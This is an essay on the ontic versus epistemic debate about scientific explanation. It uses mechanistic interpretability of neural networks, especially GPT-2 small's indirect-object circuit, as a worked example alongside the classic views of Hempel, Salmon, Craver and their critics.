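# Ontic and epistemic views of explanation in neural network interpretability

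## The question and the terms it needs

Philosophers of science disagree about what kind of thing a scientific explanation is. On the ontic view it is something in the world, usually the mechanism that produces a phenomenon. On the epistemic view it is a representation, such as a text or a diagram, that makes the phenomenon intelligible to someone. Most examples in the debate come from physics and biology. The debate also matters for mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by the causal workings of its internal parts. Researchers in this field claim to find explanations inside networks, and that claim means something different on each view.

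GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traces this behaviour to 26 internal components called attention heads and includes a diagram of how information passes between them. What explains the answer "Mary"? It could be the heads, which would have produced the same word if nobody had looked at them. It could also be the paper, or what a reader has in mind after working through it.

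### Networks, heads, features and circuits

A neural network is a mathematical function that consists of many small units, called neurons, in successive layers. Each neuron takes the numbers that the previous layer computed, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed function σ. In the notation of *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (2026), neuron *j* in layer *l* computes

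$$a_j^l = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_{jk}^l \, a_k^{l-1} + b_j^l\Big)$$

The result, $a_j^l$, is the neuron's activation. Weights stay fixed after training, while activations change with every input. The number of neurons, their layout and the choice of σ make up the architecture, which defines a family of possible networks. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) notes that a particular set of weights picks out one member of this family. Weights are normally set by gradient descent rather than by hand. This training procedure adjusts them in small steps until the network does well on its training data.

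A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a score called a logit. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on 100,000 sentences of the Mary-and-John type and found that the right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the wrong name's. A gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one ($e^{3.56} \approx 35$). The model gave the right name the higher logit in 99.3% of the sentences. Philosophers call the phenomenon to be explained the explanandum. Here the explanandum is the regularity in these results, more than the single word "Mary".

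GPT-2 small is a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. At each token's position it keeps a list of numbers, the residual stream, which the network's components read from and add to. An attention head is a component that moves information from one position to another. It computes how much weight to give each earlier position, then adds a transformed copy of the information at the highly weighted positions to the stream at the current position. Researchers say that the head "attends" to the positions with high weight. GPT-2 small has twelve layers with twelve heads each. To produce "Mary" after the final "to", the network needs information from the start of the sentence, and the heads are the components that can move it to that position.

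A feature is a property of the input that a network represents in its activations. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, give edges and textures as examples for image models and parts of speech for language models. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated properties, so researchers tend to look for features as directions in activation space, which are patterns across many neurons. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that some researchers use "feature" for the property in the input and others for the direction that represents it. Philosophers call the property the content of a representation and the direction its vehicle.

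To define a circuit, researchers treat the network as a graph, with components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. A circuit is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. Wang and colleagues used attention heads as nodes, whereas earlier work on image models used features, so researchers choose what counts as a part before they search for a circuit. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) separates this search from the later work of giving the circuit's parts a meaning that people can understand. The claim that a head belongs to the circuit therefore needs different evidence from the claim that the head copies names.

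### Ablation and patching

Observing activations shows only which activations correlate with which inputs. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments could recover the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't use the word. To find out whether a network uses some information, researchers interfere with the part that carries it and observe the output.

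Ablation removes a component's contribution and lets the rest of the network run. The crudest method is to set the component's output to zero. Wang and colleagues got noisy results this way and suspected that later components rely on the average value of what they receive, so that a zero disrupts them unnecessarily. They instead substituted the component's average activation over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. Suppose a head's output encodes that a name stands at some position and that the name is "Mary". Averaging over many names preserves the information about position but removes the name's identity. If the model then stops favouring the right name, it was using the identity encoded in that head's output.

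Patching replaces a component's activation on one input with its activation on another. In Millière and Buckner's example, a researcher runs a model on "The capital of France is" and stores every activation. The researcher then runs the model on "The capital of Germany is", which it normally completes with "Berlin", but overwrites one component's activation with the stored value from the France sentence. If the probability of "Paris" rises sharply, that component carries information that makes a difference to the answer. Repeating this for each component produces a map of which ones make a difference. Wang and colleagues used a refinement called path patching, which changes a head's activation only along chosen routes, to separate the head's direct effect on the output from its effect through other heads.

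### Exact measurement without understanding

Interventions like these are far easier on a network than on a brain. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes the science as being in an odd position. Researchers know every weight, can compute every activation exactly, can repeat any experiment perfectly and can intervene at any point. The paper compares this to a physicist being able to measure and move each atom at will. Yet nobody can explain from these numbers how a large network does most of what it does. Millière and Buckner note that a language model could in principle be written out as a single formula, but that the formula alone would be useless for explaining what the model does in a particular context.

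*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, November 2026), from the Alan Turing Institute, qualifies this a little. The researchers tested a claim that the newest language models can read the raw weights of small networks. Shown the weights of four game-playing networks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra named the right game in 12 of 12 attempts, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the weights. But much of this success came from the first layer, where each weight belongs to a known square of the board. On three new games, Astra recovered where things were but mostly missed how the games worked. It found the nine holes in a Whac-A-Mole network and named the game, but wrongly described the player as collecting a mole by stepping on it. The player also had to choose the "do nothing" action while standing there.

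In the same study, Astra also wrote a network for the game Breakout by setting the weights itself, without any training. Two models, Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each translated that network back into a short program, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states that the researchers tried. This suggests that weights are readable when they began as a program, and that trained networks are hard to read because their weights did not. The evidence is only tentative, because the study was a three-day sprint on small networks with few runs per test. But it fits Ayonrinde and Jaburi's view that the root of the problem is that nobody drew up a design for a trained network.

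### Four uses of "explains"

If someone can possess every number in a network and still lack an explanation of it, it matters what the word "explanation" refers to. Craver (2014), in *The Ontic Account of Scientific Explanation*, distinguishes four ways in which English speakers use "explains". His own example is the action potential, the electrical pulse of a nerve cell. A teacher explains it to a class; the flow of sodium and potassium ions across the cell membrane explains it; a famous set of equations by Hodgkin and Huxley explains it; and the teacher's mental representation of the mechanism explains it. The same four sentences are available for the Mary case:

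- Wang explains the model's answer to a seminar.
- The activity of certain attention heads explains the model's answer.
- The circuit diagram explains the model's answer.
- A listener's mental model of the circuit explains the model's answer.

Craver admits that the last of these strains the ear, and that people would more naturally say that the listener understands the answer.

An explanation in the sense of the first sentence can be false, or it can fail to make its audience understand. A lecturer might tell the seminar that GPT-2 small repeats the first name in the sentence. This rule gives "Mary" here, and everyone in the room could follow it and pass an exam on it. But the rule is false if the network works as Wang and colleagues claim, by discarding whichever name occurs twice. The lecturer would then have explained something to the audience but given them only an illusion of understanding.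 An accurate lecture can also leave its listeners baffled. The heads, which explain in the sense of the second sentence, can't fail in either way because they don't communicate anything to an audience.

To show that these four uses of "explain" have different senses, Craver joins two subjects in a single sentence. "The ion flows and the Hodgkin–Huxley model explain the action potential" sounds wrong, and so does "The attention heads and the circuit diagram explain the answer". The second sentence is false of the diagram if "explain" means "produce", because the diagram has no effect on what GPT-2 small computes, and false of the heads if "explain" means "convey information to an audience". "The lecture and the diagram explain the answer" sounds fine because both are ways of telling people something.

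Craver mainly distinguishes the second use from the other three. A lecture, a diagram and a mental model all depend on creatures who produce or interpret them, unlike the activity of the heads. The test supports this distinction well enough as a point about English, but it cannot show which sense a theory of scientific explanation should be about. Craver remarks in a footnote that the German verb *erklären* lacks the ambiguity because it contains the idea of making something clear.

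### The two views

On the ontic view, an explanation is the thing in the world, such as a mechanism, that is responsible for the phenomenon, whether or not anyone describes it. Papers, diagrams and lectures report the explanation, and their success depends on describing it accurately. The philosopher Wesley Salmon named the view, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* traces the contrast with "epistemic" accounts to his 1984 work.

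On the epistemic view, an explanation is a representation (a text, diagram, model or mental model) that makes a phenomenon intelligible to someone. The representation describes a mechanism, but the mechanism itself is not an explanation. In *Explanation*, their 2005 paper on the life sciences, Bechtel and Abrahamsen call explaining "essentially a cognitive activity".

In interpretability, the choice between the ontic and epistemic views affects how people read a result, even though it may look like a choice about how to use a word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, which Craver co-wrote, comes close to describing it that way. It treats relations in the world and how people convey information about them as different topics, and adds that no defender of the ontic approach denies that scientists use representations.

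The choice between the two views affects whether circuits are discovered or constructed. If the explanation is the mechanism, the circuit was in GPT-2 small before anyone looked, and Wang and colleagues either found it or did not. If the explanation is a representation, they built the circuit by taking attention heads as the parts, generating their sentences from fifteen templates, and leaving multilayer perceptrons, another major type of component, out of their interventions. Building a circuit in this sense differs from inventing one, because the researcher's hopes do not change the result of an ablation.

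*Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that the circuits researchers find can change substantially when they swap their example inputs for others with the same meaning. A defender of the ontic view can blame the search method, because the network did not change. The epistemic view allows different circuits for different purposes, but that is little help here, because equivalent examples serve the same purpose. Williams and colleagues reject the idea of one true decomposition. They argue that mechanisms contain smaller mechanisms, as a firing neuron contains ion channels that open and close, and that which level matters depends on what the researcher wants to do. An ontic theorist can agree and still hold that all the levels are real. The nesting of mechanisms does not establish Williams and colleagues' stronger claim, that a decomposition should be judged by how well it supports understanding,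 prediction and intervention instead of by how well it mirrors the network's "real" structure.

The choice also affects what would show a result to be wrong. For an ontic theorist, a description of the circuit is wrong if the heads do not work as it describes, even if it predicts every output correctly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accordingly separate behavioural faithfulness, which is agreement in outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, which is agreement in the intermediate steps. For an epistemic theorist, a description also fails if nobody can follow it, as with a printout of all the weights and activations, which contains no errors. Craver would reject the printout too, but because he holds that an explanatory text should include all and only the relevant factors. On the epistemic side, Bechtel and Abrahamsen still hold that a correct model accurately describes the relevant aspects of the mechanism.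 The hard cases for the two views are an account that matches the network step by step but is too intricate for anyone to grasp, and a simple account that gives people a working grasp of the network but misdescribes some of its steps.

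## The ontic view of explanation

### From Hempel to Salmon

The ontic view began with a complaint about statistics. In the middle of the twentieth century the leading account of explanation was Carl Hempel's, on which an explanation is an argument. Its premises state laws of nature and particular conditions, and its conclusion describes the event to be explained. If the laws hold without exception, the conclusion follows deductively. If they are statistical, the premises only make the conclusion highly probable, and this creates a difficulty. Hempel (1968), in *Maximal Specificity and Lawlikeness in Probabilistic Explanation*, considers a person who carries the malaria parasite (*I*) but also has a protective characteristic (*S*). Writing *M* for falling ill with malaria, he supposes that

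$$p(M \mid I) = 0.9 \qquad p(\text{not-}M \mid S) = 0.95$$

Both statements are true of this person. The first supports the conclusion that the person will fall ill, and the second supports the opposite. Whether or not the person falls ill, an argument with true premises "explains" the outcome. Deductive explanations can't conflict in this way, because true premises never entail both an event and its absence.

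Hempel's remedy was to make statistical explanations relative to what people know, which Railton (1989) lists as one of the ways they differ from deductive explanations. Roughly, the argument must take account of all the relevant facts known at the time. If the person falls ill and nobody knows about the protective characteristic, the argument from the parasite explains the illness. If a doctor later discovers the characteristic, the argument no longer explains the illness, although nothing about the patient has changed.

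Coffa (1974), in *Hempel's ambiguity*, argued that philosophers should reject Hempel's account of statistical explanation because it defines such explanations only relative to a body of knowledge. As Craver quotes him, Coffa thought that no account with this feature could rest on "a coherent and intelligible philosophy of explanation". Salmon (1974), in *Comments on 'Hempel's ambiguity' by J. Alberto Coffa*, called the point crucial. Hempel could distinguish a deductive argument that really explains an event from one that people merely have good grounds to accept, but he could not draw this distinction for statistical explanations. Salmon added that Laplace's Demon, an imaginary being that knows every law and can deduce every event, would have no use for Hempel's statistical explanations.

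In *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)*, part of his 1989 history of the subject, Salmon describes how Coffa and the philosopher D. H. Mellor led him to distinguish three conceptions of explanation. On the epistemic conception, to explain an event is to show that people should have expected it. On the modal conception, it is to show that the event had to happen. On the ontic conception, it is to fit the event into patterns that exist in the world, whether these are causes or other regularities. The three conceptions coincide in a deterministic world, where the conditions that make an event necessary also make it predictable. They differ when an atom decays even though its decay was very improbable. Nobody should have expected the decay, and it did not have to happen, but on the ontic conception its objective probability can still explain it, however low, because the decay belongs to a pattern that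 a statistical law describes.

Salmon used "epistemic" mainly for Hempel's view, but also for theories on which explanations transmit information or answer why-questions. Today's epistemic view requires only some representation, which need not be an argument. Wright and van Eck (2018), in *Ontic Explanation Is either Ontic or Explanatory, but Not Both*, complain that many philosophers still confuse these two senses. They also question Coffa's role in developing the ontic conception, because he wrote very little about it and most of what philosophers attribute to him comes from Salmon.

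Hempel's account had trouble with exact laws too. If a flagpole has height *h* and the sun stands at an angle θ above the horizon, the length *s* of the shadow is

$$s = \frac{h}{\tan\theta} \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad h = s\,\tan\theta$$

Hempel's model counts it as an explanation when we deduce the length of a shadow from the height of a pole, and also when we deduce the height from the shadow, even though the shadow does not explain the pole's height. Povich (2017), in *Model and World*, counts this among the examples that turned philosophers towards causes. Hempel ended his major essay by writing that explanations show how phenomena fit into a "nomic nexus", a network of laws. Salmon changed the phrase to "causal nexus".

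Povich notes that Salmon's ontic conception allowed explanations to be either structures in the world or descriptions of those structures. Craver defends the first formulation in his 2007 book *Explaining the Brain* and his 2014 paper. In the book, he says the explanation of a car accident includes the ice on the road, the whiskey and the severed brake cables. He holds that such explanations can't be true or false, or good or bad, though a report of the accident can be.

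### The argument from language

Craver supports this claim partly by distinguishing four senses of "explains", one of which is objective. He also notes that people ordinarily say that science tries to discover explanations, that some known phenomena have explanations nobody can yet give, and that a phenomenon too complex for anyone ever to understand could still have an explanation. He argues that these remarks would be awkward or nonsensical if every explanation were somebody's representation.

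He gives a reply in one of his own footnotes and credits it to the philosopher Ken Aizawa. Hempel could say that an explanation is an argument that would make an event expectable, and that an undiscovered explanation is one that nobody has yet given. An epistemic theorist can say something similar about representations in general. Mathematicians talk about undiscovered proofs without supposing that proofs are physical things.

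In her master's thesis, *Against the Linguistic Strategy for the Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation*, Fensholt (2017) reads Craver as claiming that the ontic sense of "explain" is the literal one and that the other senses depend on it. She checks this with tests linguists use to find a word's primary sense. The *Oxford English Dictionary* dates the first known use of "explain", in the sense of making something plain, to 1425, and the first use in the ontic sense to 1786. Compound forms such as "explain away" also draw on other senses. She did not complete one of the tests, and she treats the results as evidence rather than proof.

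The dates are weak evidence against Craver, since a word can acquire a legitimate sense late. Fensholt's point about what the sentences mean is stronger. "The lesion explains the patient's loss of speech" may mean only that the lesion caused it. If so, the sentence gives information about causes but not about what an explanation is. She also cites Craver's concession that the German verb *erklären* lacks the ontic sense, and asks why English should count for more than German. If the ontic view is true, its truth can't depend on which language we speak, and Craver's text contains no answer to her question.

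The first of Wright and van Eck's three arguments has the same target. They reconstruct what they call the "master argument" for the ontic view:

1. Speakers use "explanation" in several senses.
2. One philosophically legitimate sense is the ontic one.
3. In every other sense, the word refers to explanatory texts.
4. Texts only represent the actual explanations.
5. So actual explanations are things in the world.

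Wright and van Eck accept the first step but deny that it supports the second, because the way people talk does not show that philosophers should take the talk literally. They argue that a cause explains nothing until someone cites it, just as a key opens nothing until someone uses it, even though we say that keys open doors. People also say that an orbit "describes" the motion of an orbiting body, and Wright and van Eck think it would be preposterous to conclude that the world contains descriptions no one has written.

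Wright and van Eck support this with an example from the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben. If the hurricane explains the loss of life, and the hurricane is the event reported in *The Times* on Tuesday, then the event reported in *The Times* on Tuesday explains the loss of life. Like Ruben, they consider this conclusion literally false, and infer that the hurricane does not literally explain the loss of life either.

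In *Re-re-reconciling the epistemic and ontic views of explanation*, a self-published reply, Sheredos (2019) argues that the conclusion is false only if one already holds the epistemic view. For an ontic theorist, the phrase about *The Times* refers to the hurricane, and the storm is responsible for the deaths under any description. This seems right, since the conclusion is odd but true if one replaces "explains" with "caused" throughout. An epistemic theorist considers it false because mentioning a newspaper report would not help anyone understand the deaths, and the two sides disagree about whether that matters.

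Sheredos also thinks that Craver rejects steps 4 and 5, because Craver lists texts among the things that people properly call explanations. The evidence is mixed, since Craver recognises all four senses but later in the same paper writes that "The explanations are in the world" and that the scientist's task is to describe them. Sheredos agrees with Wright and van Eck on the main point, that an ambiguous word can't establish the ontic view. He thinks philosophers have to justify the ontic sense by showing that it helps them analyse what scientists do.

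These objections are about the word "explanation". An ontic theorist could drop the word, speak of "what is responsible for the phenomenon" instead, and still hold that the facts about what is responsible determine whether a scientific account is good.

### The argument from norms

Craver also argues that a theory of explanation must distinguish explanation from other scientific achievements, such as prediction and description, and good explanations from bad ones. He claims that we can't draw either distinction from a representation's format and have to look at what the representation is about.

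A model can predict a neuron's activity without explaining it. Suppose that neuron C sends signals to neurons A and B, and that A and B do not affect each other. A model could predict A's activity very well from B's, but it would not explain A's activity, because C produces both. Similarly, researchers infer that a brain region is active from changes in blood oxygen detected by a scanner, even though the activity causes those changes. The mathematics of these models does not show the direction of explanation.

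An accurate description can also fail to explain. Snell's law gives the angle at which light bends when it passes from one medium into another, but does not explain why light bends. Hodgkin and Huxley developed equations for the nerve impulse that include accurate formulas for how easily sodium and potassium ions cross the cell membrane at each voltage, but said they did not know how the membrane changes with voltage. Others later discovered channels in the membrane that open and close with the voltage, and Craver counts that discovery as the explanation the formulas lacked.

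A further norm is that an explanation should describe how something actually works, not just how it could work. A bacterium causes stomach ulcers, but doctors once believed that emotional stress did. A model of the stress theory could be elegant, predict some features of the disease and leave readers feeling that they understood it. Philosophers call such a model a how-possibly explanation. It becomes a how-actually explanation only if the causes in the model are the real ones, which improving the model's form cannot change.

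Truth is still not enough for Craver, because a true account can contain things that have no bearing on the phenomenon. His norm is that an explanatory text should include all and only the relevant factors. People with yellow fingers often get lung cancer, but an account of a smoker's cancer that lists her yellow fingers as a factor is flawed, however accurate it is about her fingers. Hempel's model has no way to exclude such additions. If a set of premises *K* implies a conclusion *P*, then adding any unrelated statement *S* that is consistent with *K* leaves the implication intact:

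$$\text{if } K \vdash P, \text{ then } (K \wedge S) \vdash P$$

Hodgkin and Huxley's equations combined with Kepler's laws of planetary motion still imply everything the equations imply alone. Hempel himself knew of this problem.

The "all" requirement is harder to meet than the "only" requirement. Craver accepts that scientists almost never describe a mechanism completely, and that they often don't want to, because a full description of one case does not generalise to others. He calls an account with gaps a mechanism sketch. For example, a theory might divide memory into encoding, storage and retrieval but leave open how the brain does any of these. Such a theory may be true but shallow. Filling the gaps deepens it, so people can use it to answer more questions about what would happen if a part changed or broke, and to see where they could intervene.

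Craver thinks that theories of explanation based on psychology have the same weakness as Hempel's. The philosopher Paul Churchland, for example, proposed that to understand something is to activate a prototype stored in the brain's neural network. Craver imagines a man called Ike who is a bookie, belongs to a gang, plays the guitar and weighs 210 pounds. An acquaintance's prototype of Ike includes all of these features. Ike's gang membership may help explain why he is a bookie, and his weight presumably does not, but the acquaintance's brain activates both together. To say which feature explains Ike's job, one has to ask what led him to it.

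This argument is much stronger than the one from language, and it works in German as well as in English. It shows that judging an explanation requires facts about causes, or about something that plays the same role, but it does not show that those facts are themselves the explanation. Similarly, a map's accuracy depends on the land, but that does not make the land a map. Fensholt finds this gap in Craver's text, where Craver first says that good accounts depend on features of the world and soon afterwards calls those features "the ontic explanation" without further argument.

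### Mechanisms, laws and symmetries

Craver mostly writes about mechanisms, but his list of possible "ontic structures" also includes laws, symmetries, statistical relevance relations, reasons and attractors. An attractor is a state, or set of states, that a system tends towards from many starting points, as a marble released anywhere in a bowl settles at the bottom. Craver thinks philosophers should be arguing about which of these structures explain, and he does not claim that they all do. So a person can accept the ontic view while doubting that every explanation cites a mechanism.

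Kaplan and Craver's 2011 rule for mechanistic models, called 3M ("model-to-mechanism mapping"), is narrower. As Povich states it, the variables in an explanatory mechanistic model must map onto specific components of the mechanism and the causal interactions between them. A formula that predicts a nerve's voltage from a variable with no counterpart in the cell would fail this rule, even if its predictions were perfect. Researchers can use the rule to check, part by part, whether a model meets the norm of how-actually explanation.

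Povich thinks it is too strict to require that a model's variables map onto a mechanism's parts. Saying what a mechanism is *not* like conveys something about it, and this can help explain the phenomenon even when no variable maps onto a part. On his Generalized Ontic Conception, a model instead explains a phenomenon if and only if it provides approximately true information about the ontic structures on which the phenomenon depends. Such information lets people answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. The kind of dependence determines the kind of explanation, so causal and mechanistic explanations are two kinds among several.

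Povich argues that philosophers drew too narrow a lesson from the flagpole example, because the dependence that explains something need not be causal. The shadow depends causally on the pole, and the pole does not depend on the shadow. But a parent who tries to share 23 strawberries equally among three children, without cutting any, will fail, and the failure depends on the fact that 3 does not divide 23. That fact isn't a cause and has no parts or activities. The normative argument needed a difference in the world between explaining something and merely predicting it, and Povich's proposal keeps that difference.

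Povich's definition also moves away from Craver, because in it the *model* explains, by informing people about what the phenomenon depends on. This is Salmon's other formulation, in which explanations describe ontic structures. An epistemic theorist could accept almost all of Povich's definition.

### General explanations and ontic constraints

Wright and van Eck's remaining two arguments would apply even if the argument from language had succeeded. One concerns generality. Salmon's and Craver's favourite examples are particular events with particular causes, such as one accident or one click of a photon detector, but scientists mostly want to explain types of event. A doctor can trace one patient's heart failure to causes in that patient's chest, whereas the scientific explanation of heart disease covers many hearts and leaves out most of what is peculiar to each. General types have no causal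 powers of their own, or as Wright and van Eck put it, "The class of hammering-events pounds no nails." They conclude that ontic theorists must either treat explanations as particular causes, which have little scientific interest, or treat them as general, in which case they are not things with causal powers in the world.

Sheredos replies that science also explains single cases, and that an ontic account suits these well. Anyone who calls such explanations uninteresting because they lack generality is judging them by an epistemic standard. But Sheredos had argued in an earlier paper that only the epistemic view can make sense of general explanations. The ontic view would then cover only single cases, which is a serious limitation. The nerve impulse in Craver's own standard example is a general phenomenon, and so is GPT-2 small's tendency to complete a certain type of sentence with the right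 name.

An ontic theorist can answer the dilemma more directly by rejecting the assumption that only particular causes count. Craver's list includes laws and statistical relevance relations, which are both general. Wright and van Eck allow in a footnote that a defender might turn to general causation, but they think this would mean giving up much of Salmon's work and most of the examples that made the view attractive. Their dilemma is therefore a serious problem for the version of the ontic view that relies on particular causes, but less of one for Povich's. The dilemma is also an objection to the norms, not just to the word. If part of what makes an explanation good is that it covers many cases, then a description can be accurate about one mechanism in every relevant detail and still fall short as an explanation.

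Wright and van Eck's last argument is against a fallback position that some defenders of the ontic view have taken. In 2013, the philosopher Phyllis Illari proposed that the two sides stop asking what explanations are and ask what makes them good. Ontic theorists could then say that an explanation must meet "ontic constraints", meaning it must accurately represent the structures responsible for the phenomenon. Wright and van Eck think this abandons the ontic view. Only representations can be accurate, so anyone who says explanations must be accurate has accepted that they are representations. They find the same tension in Craver's book, where he claims that explanations are things in the world and that such things are neither good nor bad, but also says he will clarify the norms for good and bad explanations.

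Sheredos uses Craver's distinction between senses of "explanation" to remove the tension. The norms apply to explanations in the sense of texts and models, and require them to match explanations in the ontic sense. Sheredos also asks why the agreement should count in favor of the epistemic view. If both sides hold that structures in the world determine whether a representation succeeds, it could equally be the epistemic theorists who have conceded.

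Philosophers still disagree about whether ontic or epistemic constraints on explanation come first. Craver holds that ontic constraints do, since a text conveys explanatory information only if it describes the structures responsible for the phenomenon. Van Eck has argued that epistemic constraints do, because scientists must discover a structure before they can describe it. This argument confuses what scientists must do first with what makes an explanation correct. A doctor has to read a thermometer to know a patient's temperature, but the temperature determines whether the reading is correct.

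Wright and van Eck also call the ontic constraint a truism, because everyone agrees that an explanation should be accurate. That is fair if the constraint requires only accuracy, but Craver's norms also require relevance. The account that mentions the smoker's yellow fingers and the formula that predicts one neuron from another are both accurate, but neither is an explanation. An epistemic theorist can also adopt a norm of relevance, but must then say what makes a factor relevant. For the smoker's cancer, the obvious answer is that the factor helped to cause it. The objection therefore does not defeat Craver's norms, but this does not support his claim that the explanation *is* the mechanism, because the norms are the same whether one calls the mechanism the explanation or what an explanation has to get right.

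## The epistemic view and accounts that combine the two

### Bechtel and Abrahamsen's argument

Bechtel and Abrahamsen agree with Salmon that mechanisms are real systems in nature. They consider this his important insight because it frees philosophers from having to say what kind of thing a law of nature is. But they deny that the mechanism itself explains anything. People explain it using representations, which can be sentences, equations, diagrams, physical models, or models in their own heads. To explain how the heart pumps blood, for example, they represent its chambers and valves, what each of them does, and the timing that keeps the blood moving in one direction.

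Their main evidence is that people sometimes give incorrect explanations. A doctor who blamed an ulcer on emotional stress described a mechanism, but no such mechanism was at work in the patient's stomach, so it can't have been the doctor's explanation. The same reasoning applies to explanations that have gaps or are worse than their rivals. In full, the argument is:

1. Some explanations are false, some have gaps, and some are better than others.
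2. A mechanism is never false or full of gaps, and it is not a better or worse account of anything. It simply operates.
3. So explanations that are false or have gaps are not mechanisms.
4. Good explanations are the same kind of thing as bad ones.
5. So no explanation is a mechanism.

Craver accepts the claim about mechanisms, since he holds that explanations in the ontic sense are neither good nor bad. He would have to reject step 4, which Bechtel and Abrahamsen leave unstated. He could say that a false explanation isn't a kind of explanation, just as a decoy duck isn't a kind of duck. The history of ulcers gives step 4 some support. Doctors taught the theory that stress causes ulcers, tested it, and replaced it with a theory about a bacterium. They were comparing theories throughout, so the things scientists grade and replace are representations. Craver doesn't deny this, and it leaves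 open whether the word "explanation" can also refer to the bacterium causing ulcers.

In the manuscript version of the paper, the caption to a drawing of the heart mistakenly calls the two upper chambers, the atria, the "right aorta" and the "left aorta". This kind of error is possible only in a representation of the heart, not in the heart itself.

Bechtel and Abrahamsen also point out that mechanisms operated long before scientists discovered them and used them to explain anything. This won't persuade an ontic theorist, who can say that the explanation existed all along without anyone knowing it.

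Their view leads them to study how scientists use representations, a subject Craver treats as secondary. They observe that biologists often read a paper's abstract and then go straight to the figures. A diagram can show several interactions at once, whereas a text has to describe them one after another. The biochemist Christian de Duve recalled that when an experiment on a liver enzyme failed unexpectedly, he remembered another scientist's diagrams of granules clumping together at a certain acidity. He concluded that the enzyme was attached to some structure in the cell, which led him to discover the lysosome. Two representations can therefore contain the same information but differ in what people manage to work out from them.

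### Texts, audiences and research programmes

Later opponents of the ontic view agree that explanations are representations, but they differ over what else an explanation involves. *Mechanistic explanation without the ontic conception* (Wright, 2012) treats an explanation as a text, in a broad sense that includes diagrams and models. In one of Wright's examples, a loudspeaker squeals during band practice because the microphone keeps picking up its sound and feeding it back. The loop consists of vibrations, guitars and amplifiers, whereas an explanation of the squeal refers to things, is approximately true, and can be justified. Wright requires a good explanation to describe the causes accurately and to give people knowledge of how the thing works, which he distinguishes from a mere feeling of understanding.

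Potochnik (2016), in *Scientific Explanation*, agrees that an explanation must depict what is responsible for the phenomenon, but adds that it must also be able to create understanding in the people who want it explained. Her example is vampire bats, which regurgitate blood after a night's hunting for members of their group that found no food. One answer to why they share rather than not share is that unsuccessful hunters run such a high risk of starving that bats do better if they share, because others later share with them. Another answer would describe how the habit passes from one generation to the next, through genes or learning. Potochnik holds that both answer the same question about the same trait, but that a biologist who wants to know about natural selection would not count the answer about inheritance as an explanation at all.

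The philosopher David Lewis held that the whole truth about an event's causal history is *the* explanation of the event, and that audiences only affect how much of it people tell them. Potochnik replies that details about inheritance would make the account of starvation worse, because they would wrongly suggest that the advantage of sharing depends on how bats pass on the habit. This seems too strong, since an author could include these details without misleading anyone by stating that the advantage does not depend on how the habit is passed on. Her example does show that an audience's interests determine which causes are worth describing to it, although those interests don't affect how often bats starve.

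*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) describes Potochnik's proposal and several older ones as "programmatic and informal" and offers a formal account of causal explanation based on a theory of conversation. In that account, explaining means answering questions about what would have happened if things had been different. The paper reports that several familiar virtues of explanations follow from this account without further assumptions. It does not claim that explanation is just like other communication.

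In *Representing and Explaining*, Bokulich calls her view "eikonic", from the Greek word for an image. On this view, researchers explain, in the first instance, a phenomenon as their own research programme conceives it. Hochstein (2023) discusses one of her examples in *Dimensions of explanation*. Physicists who study how large bodies of water flow usually represent water as one continuous substance, although they know it consists of molecules, and they explain the flow of this continuous substance. A good explanation must therefore suit the programme's way of representing the phenomenon. However, Bokulich holds that the world limits which representations are adequate for a given purpose. In a talk titled *Toward an Eikonic Conception of Explanation*, she listed room for ontic constraints among the advantages of her view.

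According to Potochnik, an audience's interests can affect the explanation even after everyone has agreed on what to explain. In Bokulich's account, the research programme affects the explanation earlier, when researchers decide what the phenomenon is. For example, Wang and colleagues measured how much higher GPT-2 small scores one name than another. Researchers interested in grammar could describe the same outputs as finding the right indirect object, and might then look for something else in the network.

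Bokulich's view has trouble accounting for disagreement. If researchers in each programme explain only their own version of a phenomenon, those in different programmes could never give rival explanations of the same thing. But doctors who blamed stress and doctors who blamed the bacterium disagreed about what caused the same ulcers. The words "in the first instance" may allow for this, if researchers who explain the phenomenon as they represent it also explain, less directly, the phenomenon in the world.

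### False stories that satisfy an audience

The most serious objection that ontic theorists raise is that if an explanation is whatever makes a phenomenon intelligible, then a false story that satisfies its audience seems to be a good explanation. The stress theory satisfied many doctors and patients, and a seminar audience could be just as satisfied with the false rule that GPT-2 small repeats the first name in a sentence.

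Wright replies that the epistemic view does not require its defenders to judge explanations only by how well they communicate. They can adopt Craver's norms, including accuracy, and still deny that the mechanism is itself an explanation. Hochstein quotes a related point from the philosopher Jonathan Waskan about the word "understand". Alchemists felt that they understood combustion, whereas chemists actually understand it. If understanding something requires getting it right, then the seminar, though satisfied, has not understood the network.

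This reply answers the objection, but it creates a problem for epistemic theorists who think that fictions can explain, such as Bokulich and the philosopher Henk de Regt. Bokulich traces much of the resistance to this idea to the ontic conception. Oleksowicz (2023), in *Ontic or epistemic conception of explanation*, borrows de Regt's example of the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who developed his theory of light with a model of vortices that do not exist. Epistemic theorists must either deny that Maxwell's model explains or find some way other than accuracy to exclude the stress theory.

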